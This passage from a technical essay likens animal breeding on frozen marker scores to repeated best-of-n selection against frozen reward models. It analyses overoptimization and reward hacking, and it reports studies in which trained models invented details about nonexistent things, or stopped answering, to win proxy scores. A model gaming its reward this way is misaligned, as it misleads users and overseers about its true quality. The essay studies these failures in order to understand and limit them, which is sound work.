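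Bastiaansen and colleagues found the reverse in their simulation, where accuracy fell furthest for the trait with very few important genes. Their simulated breeder selected on a single trait, while the chicken breeders split their selection among 16, so the important genes probably stayed variable for longer in the chickens. How long a score stays accurate for a trait with few important genes may therefore depend mostly on how hard the breeder selects on that trait.

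In *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015) selected hens on marker scores, and those hens outperformed conventionally selected ones in most traits. But the team retrained the model every generation, so the result is not evidence that a frozen score would work.

The longest series comes from commercial pigs. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* (Viana, da Silva and Lopes, 2025) cites average losses of accuracy between the first and ninth generations after training of 19% for a growth trait and 41% for a fitness trait related to litter size. These losses are smaller than the simulated fall of about 60%, from about 0.36 to 0.14, over nine generations of selection on a frozen score. The pig study was again an analysis of existing records, and the breeders presumably kept updating their selection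 scores.

In broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, most of the loss of accuracy came early. Hidalgo Moreno, in *Changes in Genetic Parameters and Accuracy of Genomic Selection* (2021), used seven years of company records, with 820,110 growth measurements and 154,318 genotyped birds. Averaged over four traits, accuracy was 36% lower in the grandchildren of the training birds than in their children, but only another 4 percentage points lower in the great-grandchildren. Without DNA data, accuracy fell by 51% and then by another 26 points.

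The size of the first drop depends on how accuracy is measured. The figures above come from correlating the predictions with the birds' later measurements. Hidalgo Moreno also compared predictions made without the later data to predictions made from all the data. By this method, accuracy fell 14% from children to grandchildren and another 2 points after that. Both methods show a large first loss and a small second one, but their estimates of the first loss differ by a factor of more than two.

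Some of the measured loss may also be an artefact of using an outdated heritability. In real flocks, researchers usually estimate accuracy by correlating the score with the measured trait and dividing by the square root of heritability. Selection can lower heritability. In a pig population that Hidalgo Moreno studied, heritability fell by about 50% for growth traits over ten years. If a researcher keeps using the old value after heritability has halved, the estimated accuracy will be 29% too low, even if the score ranks the animals as well as before.

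### Why large datasets make accuracy last

A marker model predicts partly from family resemblance, which fades within a few generations, and partly from the effects of particular stretches of chromosome, which stay useful for longer.

How much the model relies on each part depends on the amount of data. Animals in a closed breeding population inherit long stretches of DNA from a limited number of ancestors, so the population has far fewer independent chromosome segments than DNA sites. The number of segments is approximately 4 × effective population size × genome length in Morgans. For broilers with an effective size of 44 and a genome of 30 Morgans, this gives about 5,300. Hidalgo Moreno got a similar number, 5,173, from the birds' DNA.

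If a breeder has accurate information on far fewer animals than there are genome segments, the model can't separate the segments' effects and has to rely on family resemblance. With enough information, it can estimate nearly every segment's effect directly. More measurements of the same trait also help by reducing the error in each estimate.

A score trained on a small dataset might predict 20% of the genetic variance through families and 5% through segments. Its accuracy would be the square root of 0.25, or 0.50. A score trained on a large dataset might predict 10% through families and 40% through segments, for an accuracy of 0.71. Once the family information is gone, the accuracies fall to 0.22 and 0.63 if the segments keep their effects. The first score has then lost more than half of its accuracy, compared with about a tenth for the second.

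The pig results fit this explanation. The growth trait, which kept more of its accuracy, had about 162,000 records, compared with about 28,000 for the fitness trait. But the growth trait was also more heritable, which made each record more informative, so the comparison can't separate the effect of heritability from the effect of the number of records.

The broiler dataset had far more genotyped birds than segments, and Hidalgo Moreno expected only a small decline, but by the usual measure accuracy fell by more than a third in one generation. Hidalgo Moreno suggests strong selection as one possible explanation, and epistasis may also have contributed.

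## The arithmetic of repeated best-of-n and distillation

A developer can select a language model's answers on a frozen score much as a breeder selects on old marker effects. One round of best-of-n with distillation has four steps:

1. Draw n answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with the frozen evaluator and keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. Train the model on the kept answers until it produces similar ones in a single try.
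4. Start the next round from the trained model.

The arithmetic is simplest if step 3 trains the model to give each answer exactly as often as step 2 would have kept it. Real training only approximates this, but assuming it isolates the effect of selection.

### Many small rounds as one large one

Suppose 99% of the starting model's answers to a prompt score below some threshold. The best of four answers is below it only if all four are, which happens 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of the time. After exact distillation, 96.1% of the new model's answers are below the threshold. In the second round, the best of four answers from the new model is below it (0.99⁴)⁴ = 0.99¹⁶ = 85.1% of the time, the same as for the best of 16 answers from the starting model. In general, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^M.

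Answers from the original top 1% make up 3.9% of all answers after one round of best-of-4, 14.9% after two, 47.4% after three and 92.4% after four.

The rule predates language models. Goldberg and Deb derived it in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* for programs that search for good solutions by imitating breeding. Their "tournament" method is the same as best-of-n, since it draws a few candidates at random and copies the best one.

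Four rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-256 but need only 16 answers per prompt instead of 256, though they require training four times. Repeating small rounds also makes it easy to reach extreme selection without noticing, since ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that under the exact loop, the model eventually gives only answers with the highest possible score, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. For example, if an evaluator only passes or fails answers and the model starts with a 10% pass rate, three rounds of best-of-4 raise that rate to 34%, then 81%, then 99.9%. If 30% of the original passing answers contained faulty reasoning that the evaluator can't detect, 30% of passing answers still will after any number of rounds.

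### BOND and WIND

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) turned the n^M rule into a training method at Google DeepMind. The method, best-of-N distillation, trains a model to match the distribution of best-of-N answers. Training only to imitate the winning answers can leave the model's output too spread out, while measuring the mismatch in the opposite direction can make the output collapse onto a few kinds of answer, so BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two measures.

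The iterative version keeps n small. The model learns to match the best-of-n answers of an "anchor", an earlier copy of itself, and then the current model becomes the new anchor. In a summarization experiment, runs with a fixed target of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off, sooner for smaller n, while iterative runs with n = 2 or 4 kept raising the score. At the same distance from the starting model, both kinds of run had about the same scores, as the n^M rule predicts.

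Google trained its Gemma 1.1 models with J-BOND, a variant of BOND that needs less computation. J-BOND compares one answer from the current model with two from an anchor model that is gradually updated toward it. The training curves in the paper show the reward model's score, so we can't tell from them whether true quality improved as much. Sessa and colleagues expect overoptimization if N becomes too large.

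Yang and colleagues developed WIND, short for "win rate dominance", from their study of where iterated best-of-n leads. They also analysed a version that blends the new model with the starting model after every round. This version converges to a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the starting model. WIND approximates that compromise with only two sampled answers per prompt. Its mathematical guarantee includes a term for the evaluator's errors, and running more rounds does not reduce that term.

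WIND's developers tested it and their own variant of J-BOND on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the same existing preference model to judge the answers. The table gives the results on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and MT-Bench, a chat test scored by GPT-4.

| Round | WIND, GSM8k | WIND, MT-Bench | J-BOND variant, GSM8k | J-BOND variant, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
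| 1 | 75.8% | 7.99 | 76.1% | 7.86 |
| 2 | 76.2% | 8.06 | 75.7% | 7.85 |
| 3 | 77.2% | 8.20 | 76.1% | 7.78 |

The differences are small, and some may be due to chance. But both methods approximate iterated best-of-n, and only one improved steadily, so the details of training probably matter as well as the amount of selection.

### Shrinking gains from a perfect evaluator

Suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution and the evaluator is perfect, so the proxy and target are the same. The table shows the results of exact rounds of best-of-4, with scores in units of the starting standard deviation. The last column is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the starting model.

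| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 2.34 | 0.45 | 3.17 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 2.83 | 0.39 | 4.55 |

The first round raises the mean by 1.03 and the fourth by just under 0.5. In the breeder's equation, accuracy is 1 throughout and selection intensity stays slightly above 1, so the slowdown comes from the standard deviation, which shrinks because the kept answers have similar scores. In breeding, the reshuffling of genes restores part of the lost spread in each generation, but exact distillation restores none of it.

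A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would miss this. If no two answers tie, the best of four answers beats a fifth from the same model four times out of five, so every new model wins 80% of comparisons with the previous one. Comparisons with the starting model instead make improvement look almost finished while the mean score is still rising. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that best-of-n can win at most n/(n + 1) of these comparisons, which is 80% after one round, 94.1% after two, 98.5% after three and 99.6% after four.

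### Distance from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the model. For each answer the new model gives, one divides its probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound, though researchers had commonly treated it as exact. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each half the time, and the evaluator scores one of them higher. Even if best-of-n always returns the better answer, it only doubles that answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 4.55 for best-of-256 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when every answer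 is so improbable that the n samples almost never include the same one twice, which is plausible for long essays but not for one-word replies.

Because log(n^M) is M × log n, the limit rises by almost the same amount in every later round. For best-of-4, that amount approaches log 4, or 1.39. When Sessa and colleagues trained a Gemma model with J-BOND, KL divergence similarly grew in a straight line. Eight rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-65,536. That is slightly more selection than in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt to see how far a proxy can mislead.

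Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution, the mean score can rise by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Doubling this maximum therefore takes four times the KL divergence. Four rounds of best-of-4 reach a KL divergence of 4.55 and raise the mean score by 2.83 standard deviations, while the most any training method could gain at that divergence is 3.02.

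KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Training can also increase the KL divergence by changing a model's wording in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the target.

### An imperfect evaluator

Suppose the proxy and the target are jointly normal among the starting model's answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The target then gains 0.60 times as much as the proxy, as in the breeder's equation. This ratio holds in every round because the relationship between the two is the same at every proxy score.

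| Rounds of best-of-4 | Mean proxy score | Mean target | Accuracy among the current model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 0.28 |

Accuracy falls by more than half, even though the evaluator judges individual answers as well as it did before. As with a frozen marker score, selection has removed the differences that the score predicts and left the others. A fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that the evaluator has stopped working on the new answers.

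The target rises more slowly over time but never falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this the benign case. The paper defines the error as the difference between proxy and target. It shows that with normal distributions, the target can rise without limit even as its correlation with the proxy among the highest scorers approaches zero. This holds even if the errors are correlated with the target, as long as the target varies more than the errors.

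Even here, freezing the evaluator reduces the second round's gain, because the evaluator repeats its errors. An answer that it overrated in the first round gets the same undeserved advantage in the second. If the errors were fresh random noise, as when new people rate the answers in each round, the second round would add about 0.52 to the target instead of 0.44. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, worked out how noise weakens tournament selection. Their model accurately predicted how quickly a genetic algorithm converged on a simple bit-counting task.

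### Conditions for a decline

The target can fall in the exact loop only if higher-scoring answers are, at some point, worse on average. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then pushes answers past the length where that stops being true.

A small change to the normal example produces such a decline. Suppose the expected target for an answer with proxy score s is 0.6s − 0.15(s² − 1) instead of 0.6s. The expected target then rises with the proxy score up to s = 2 and falls beyond it. The correlation between proxy and target among the starting model's answers is still exactly 0.60, because the added curve is symmetric around the average score.

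Rare loopholes can also cause a decline. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the evaluator scores above everything else, but these answers are of average quality. A check of 500 answers has a 61% chance of including none. The next table gives the mean target under all three assumptions, again for best-of-4 and a correlation of 0.60 among ordinary answers.

| Rounds | Straight-line relationship | Higher scores harmful above 2 | Loophole in 1 of 1,000 answers | Share of answers using the loophole |
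|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 64.1% |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 98.3% |

After two rounds the loophole has barely reduced the gain, but after six it has removed nearly all of it. In the curved case, the target seems to level off in the second and third rounds, then declines. Neither course can be predicted from the accuracy measured at the start.

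In the loophole example, the target returns to its starting level because the flawed answers are of average quality. If they were worse than average, the target would end below that level. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that if very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, training can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while barely improving the target, even with a penalty on KL divergence. If the errors have lighter tails and are independent of the target, training with the same penalty can improve the target without limit.

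Experiments are needed to show which assumption fits real reward models. Gao and colleagues measured a rise followed by a fall, which independent normal errors can't produce. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

### The loop beside a breeding programme

| Part of the process | Breeding on frozen marker effects | Exact best-of-n loop | Actual model training |
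|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Animals or plants in one population | Answers to one prompt | Answers to many prompts |
| Proxy | Sum of estimated marker effects | Any fixed score | Usually a reward model |
| Inheritance | A random half of each parent's genes | Perfect copying | Approximate copying |
| New combinations | Recombination | None | Possible through generalization |
| Other sources of novelty | Mutation | None | Training errors and new prompts |
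| Chance losses | Drift in small populations | None | Possible with few samples |

The same mathematics of selection applies in both fields. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the best of four candidates gives a selection intensity of 1.03, whether the candidates are calves or paragraphs. The only biological assumption in the breeder's equation is about what offspring inherit, and the exact loop assumes perfect copying.

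The exact loop produces no new combinations. Sessa and colleagues proved that best-of-N only multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor of at most N. After four rounds of best-of-4, an answer that the starting model gave once in a million tries can appear at most 256 times in a million, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

Breeding has no such restriction. Yoo's fruit flies gained more than 36 genetic standard deviations in about 88 generations of selection that kept one fly in five. A best-of-5 loop also keeps one candidate in five, but with normal scores and a perfect evaluator, 88 exact rounds would raise the mean by only about 17 standard deviations. Even that gain is unrealistic because it depends on answers that the starting model would give less than once in 10⁶⁰ tries. The flies gained more, despite imperfect measurement, because recombination and, to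 a lesser extent, new mutations kept producing gene combinations that no founder had.

By Goldberg and Deb's formula for genetic algorithms, tournaments of four take about five rounds to fill a population of 256 distinct candidates with copies of the best one. Selection alone can only find the best candidate already in the population. To improve on it, the algorithm has to combine good parts of different candidates, and if selection has discarded a useful part, mutation may take a long time to bring it back.

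Actual training lies somewhere between the exact loop and breeding. A model's parameters affect all its answers, so training on the selected answers also changes the probability of answers that were never sampled. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on one set of problems may do so on others, and may combine the habit with a proof technique it learned elsewhere. Like recombination, this can produce new combinations. But breeders can use the known rules of inheritance to calculate how much variation the next generation will have, while no comparable rule predicts what a language model will generalize from its selected answers.

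The comparison of training errors with mutation is even looser. Mutations occur independently of whether they are useful, while training errors can be systematic, like the collapse onto a few kinds of answer that BOND tries to avoid. New prompts are closer to a change of environment, such as the nitrogen fertilizer in the Illinois maize experiment, because they can expose differences in ability that the old prompts did not. Finite samples probably cause something like drift. If a rare but useful kind of answer isn't among the kept answers in one round, the model may give it even less often in the next.

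Breeding simulations are least informative about whether the target will decline, because most of them assume that gene effects are additive, in which case a frozen score can become useless but not harmful. This limit does not apply to reward models, since the value of a longer answer or a more confident tone depends on the rest of the answer and on how long or confident it already is. The closest parallel in breeding is epistasis strong enough to turn a useful variant into a harmful one.

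## Frozen reward models and the fall in true quality

Mathematically, the target can keep rising, level off or fall under repeated best-of-n, depending on how proxy and target are related among the highest-scoring answers. To find out which happens with real reward models, researchers have to keep optimizing against a frozen one and measure true quality as they go.

### A large model in place of human judges

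Human judgements are too expensive for this, because small changes in quality take very many comparisons to detect. Gao and colleagues instead let a large reward model define the target. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
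2. The team trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices.
3. It froze each proxy and optimized a language model against it, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. It scored the answers from every stage with both the proxy and the gold model.

The target is known exactly, as in a breeding simulation, but this means the experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

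With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how fast the gains erode. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

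True quality peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or an n of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. Since exact rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one large selection, the formula also gives a curve for repeated rounds:

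| Exact rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 10.09 | 1.16 |
| 19 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 25.3 | −0.03 |

A developer would probably take this curve for a plateau from the fourth round to the sixth. The last row is far beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested.

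### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for proxies of every size. Even large proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

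The larger of the two language models tested, with 6 billion parameters rather than 1.2 billion, gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger model therefore did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The target there was GPT-4's judgement of the answers.

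### Newer models and checkable answers

These experiments used models that are now old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the data by a larger factor than the last. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest proxy the logarithm without the square root fitted about equally well.

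*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a plateau instead of a fall in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against frozen proxies from the same two families. The gold score was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the small decline to the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak in a run with a weaker penalty, and at most 0.007 in runs with stronger ones.

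The plateau in the average score concealed large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues also asked the models 300 factual questions, along with about 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist:

| Trained model and proxy | Correct answers, before and after | Questions left unanswered, before and after | Invented details about nonexistent things, before and after |
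|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 41%, 35% | 10%, 10% | 83%, 97% |
| Llama, Qwen proxy | 35%, 30% | 21%, 10% | 95%, 100% |
| Qwen, Llama proxy | 41%, 21% | 10%, 67% | 83%, 17% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 35%, 2% | 21%, 98% | 95%, 30% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, and the models trained on it learned to make details up. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, and the models trained on it mostly stopped answering. They invented less as a result, but the Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. This would be a steep decline if the target had been correct answers to factual questions.

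Best-of-n seems less harmful on tasks with checkable answers. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Correctness rarely fell as n grew, and every fall was on a coding task. For two sets of mathematics problems, they also drew 256 answers per problem and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no fall in correctness was statistically significant.

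One of those sets was GSM8k, which contains school maths problems. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the usual rise and fall on it with several reward models. The choice of reward model probably explains much of the disagreement. Gui and colleagues may also have seen so few falls because their n was small, since the gold score in the worked example above is still rising at n = 256.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that write out their reasoning before judging do better on validation data than those that judge immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a language model against the reward models.

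### Three explanations for the fall

When simulated selection uses frozen marker effects, true quality levels off but does not fall, because gene effects are additive. Three things could make a reward model's highest-scoring answers worse than those that score slightly lower.

If a reward model occasionally overrates an answer by a huge amount, most of the very highest scores will be mistakes of this kind. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens when the reward model's errors are unrelated to quality. If the errors are normally distributed, true quality keeps rising under selection. With Laplace-distributed errors, where large values are more common, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common still, it eventually falls back to the starting model's average.

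*Catastrophic Goodhart* looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores one of them gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A targeted search for text with extreme scores found only modest gains, on text that the chat model would almost never write. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the scores and not the errors, and a sample of 16,000 answers is too small to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million. Still, heavy tails are probably not the main reason for the decline Gao and colleagues saw. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes it to errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

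A reward model's errors can lower true quality even if they aren't heavy-tailed. Suppose a reward model gives wrong answers a lower average score than right ones, but its scores for wrong answers vary more. The top-scoring answer will usually be right when there are a few candidates but wrong when there are thousands. Gui and colleagues showed that normally distributed errors of this kind can make best-of-n selection worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, true quality fell even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

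In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found clear cases of features that the proxy overvalues. About 8% of a chat assistant's answers in their preference data were lists, and people did not favour them. After reinforcement learning, roughly half the answers were lists. Summaries became about twice as long, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the unearned score came from formatting by removing headings, bullet points and similar features from the answers and scoring them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned score when both model and proxy came from the Qwen family, but for at most 4% with the Llama proxy. Length accounted for an estimated 14% to 30%, though this estimate is based on a correlation. Together, formatting and length explained no more than half of the unearned score.

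Correcting for length is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. When Wang and colleagues penalized length, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 60.4% of comparisons, compared to 66.6% without the penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size on the same data, varying only the random starting conditions. On ordinary test pairs, the models' accuracies differed by about one percentage point or less. But they disagreed about the answers that scored highest with any one of them, and the disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on. These answers were unlike the training data. At least some of the models must have been wrong about them, and there was no way to tell which from the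 preference data.

In best-of-n, every answer still comes from the starting model, so an answer can be unlike the training data only by being rare. Gao's proxies learned from 90,000 comparisons in total, while the largest experiment picked one answer out of 60,000 for a single prompt, so the proxies were trained on few answers that unusual. More training data should therefore help. When Wang and colleagues increased it from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 pairs, the share of the gain in proxy score that came without real improvement fell from 42% to 25% to 17% with best-of-64.

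All three explanations involve errors among the highest-scoring answers, and *Chasing the Tail* (2025) isolates their effect by using deliberately faulty proxies. A proxy that reversed the order of the best answers looked acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. Training succeeded when the proxy ranked the best answers correctly, even if its scores for bad answers were wrong.

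True quality can start to fall before selection becomes extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a small example exactly, starting from an average quality of 0.31. Selection raises quality to about 0.68 before quality drops toward 0.10 if the proxy overrates rare bad answers, but quality falls from the start if the proxy overrates an answer that is already common.

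### Ensembles and KL penalties

Reward models trained on the same data make partly different mistakes, so averaging several should cancel some of them. Two more cautious rules are to take the lowest score or to subtract points when the models disagree. Coste and colleagues tested both with five proxies and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In best-of-n with n up to 12,500, the gold score never fell under either rule. It ended about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Plain averaging was less safe, because one model that scores an answer far too high can raise the average, and the gold score did fall when the training data included the wrong labels.

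Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times larger, and the final result was clearly worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. Theirs worked best when the members differed in their original training on general text as well as in their training on preferences. In best-of-n, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, against 85.3% for the average single reward model. But all members of an ensemble scored lists and long summaries too highly, so no combination of their scores could correct those errors. Wang and colleagues got a worse result when they used the lower of two proxies' scores as the reward. The answers grew to an average of 728 tokens (words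 or pieces of words), and their win rate dropped to 61.4%, below the 66.6% for a single proxy. This ensemble was weaker than the ones Coste and colleagues used because it had only two members, but those members came from different model families, which might have been expected to help.

A KL penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't correct the proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the harm from an imperfect proxy can grow exponentially as the penalty decreases.

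### How many answers to draw

A developer who uses best-of-n can avoid a decline in true quality by choosing a smaller n, but it is hard to know where quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods and offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the best setting. In the analysis by Gui and colleagues, however, quality falls only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average somewhere along the ranking. With n = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model's accuracy over all answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the chosen ones.

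Gui and colleagues turned this into a test for tasks with known correct answers. They checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were worse than average on half of the data. If so, they limited n to the value that worked best on that half, then tested that limit on the other half. The test reliably identified the cases where a limit helped, though simple ranking accuracy did about as well.

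Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose a rule that needs no correct answers. They assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

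n = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 answers if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. Small errors in the estimates could therefore move the limit a great deal. In practice, Yano and colleagues fit two normal curves to the unlabelled scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers. This would fail if the reward model usually scored wrong answers higher, which is also when a limit would be most useful.

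Other results concern how n should depend on the quality of the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case in which the loss grows with the reward model's typical error times the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of answers doubles the loss. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. For best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly as a power of the number of comparisons.

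### One long run and separate rounds

Nearly all of these experiments optimize once against a frozen reward model, either in one large selection or in one training run. For exact best-of-n with distillation, repeated rounds are equivalent to one larger selection, so the 32 answers per prompt in the tests by Gui and colleagues correspond to two and a half rounds of best-of-4. Gui and colleagues warn that no set of answers, however large, can show what happens at a larger n. A developer who finds no decline up to best-of-256, which is equivalent to four rounds of best-of-4, therefore cannot tell from that result what would happen in a fifth round.

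Gao and colleagues also derived a formula for reinforcement learning split into k rounds. If each round covers a distance of d/k, it adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, for a total of d(α − β log d + β log k). Splitting the run adds βd log k because every round starts again on the steep early part of the curve. But this assumes a newly trained reward model in each round. With a frozen reward model, the second round continues on the same curve where the first stopped, and the extra term disappears.

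The plateau that Wang and colleagues found may not carry over to separate rounds either. Their KL penalty always measured the distance from the original model. If a developer measures it from the latest model instead, each round can move the model further from the original, with no limit on the total distance. Returning to the original model before each round avoids this but gives up the progress made so far. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a new reward model in each round in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, but models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

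A best-of-n experiment also can't show what happens when a model generalizes from the selected answers, because it samples only from the starting model and so can't test how the proxy would score new kinds of answers. Reinforcement learning comes closer to repeated rounds of selection in this respect. At each of 600 steps, Wang and colleagues had the current model generate eight new answers to each of 64 prompts, scored them with the same frozen proxy and adjusted the model slightly.

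## Self-training through the same filter

Developers can also select in a few large rounds, with a full training run after each. They mostly do this on tasks where a fixed filter passes or fails each answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key. The loop is the same as in best-of-n with distillation, except that the filter may keep several of the model's solutions to a problem, or none.

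*AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that some methods continue training the latest model in each round, while others retrain the original model on the newest solutions. Restarting from the original model limits how far the model can drift, because only the solutions carry over between rounds.

If training copied the kept solutions exactly, then after one round the model would give only passing solutions to every problem it had solved at least once. Best-of-n would take more rounds because it keeps a failing answer when all n fail. Later rounds can help only because real training copies imperfectly and also generalizes, which lets the model solve problems it had failed before. The proxy is the pass rate on the training problems, and the target is success on unseen problems.

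### STaR and ReST-EM

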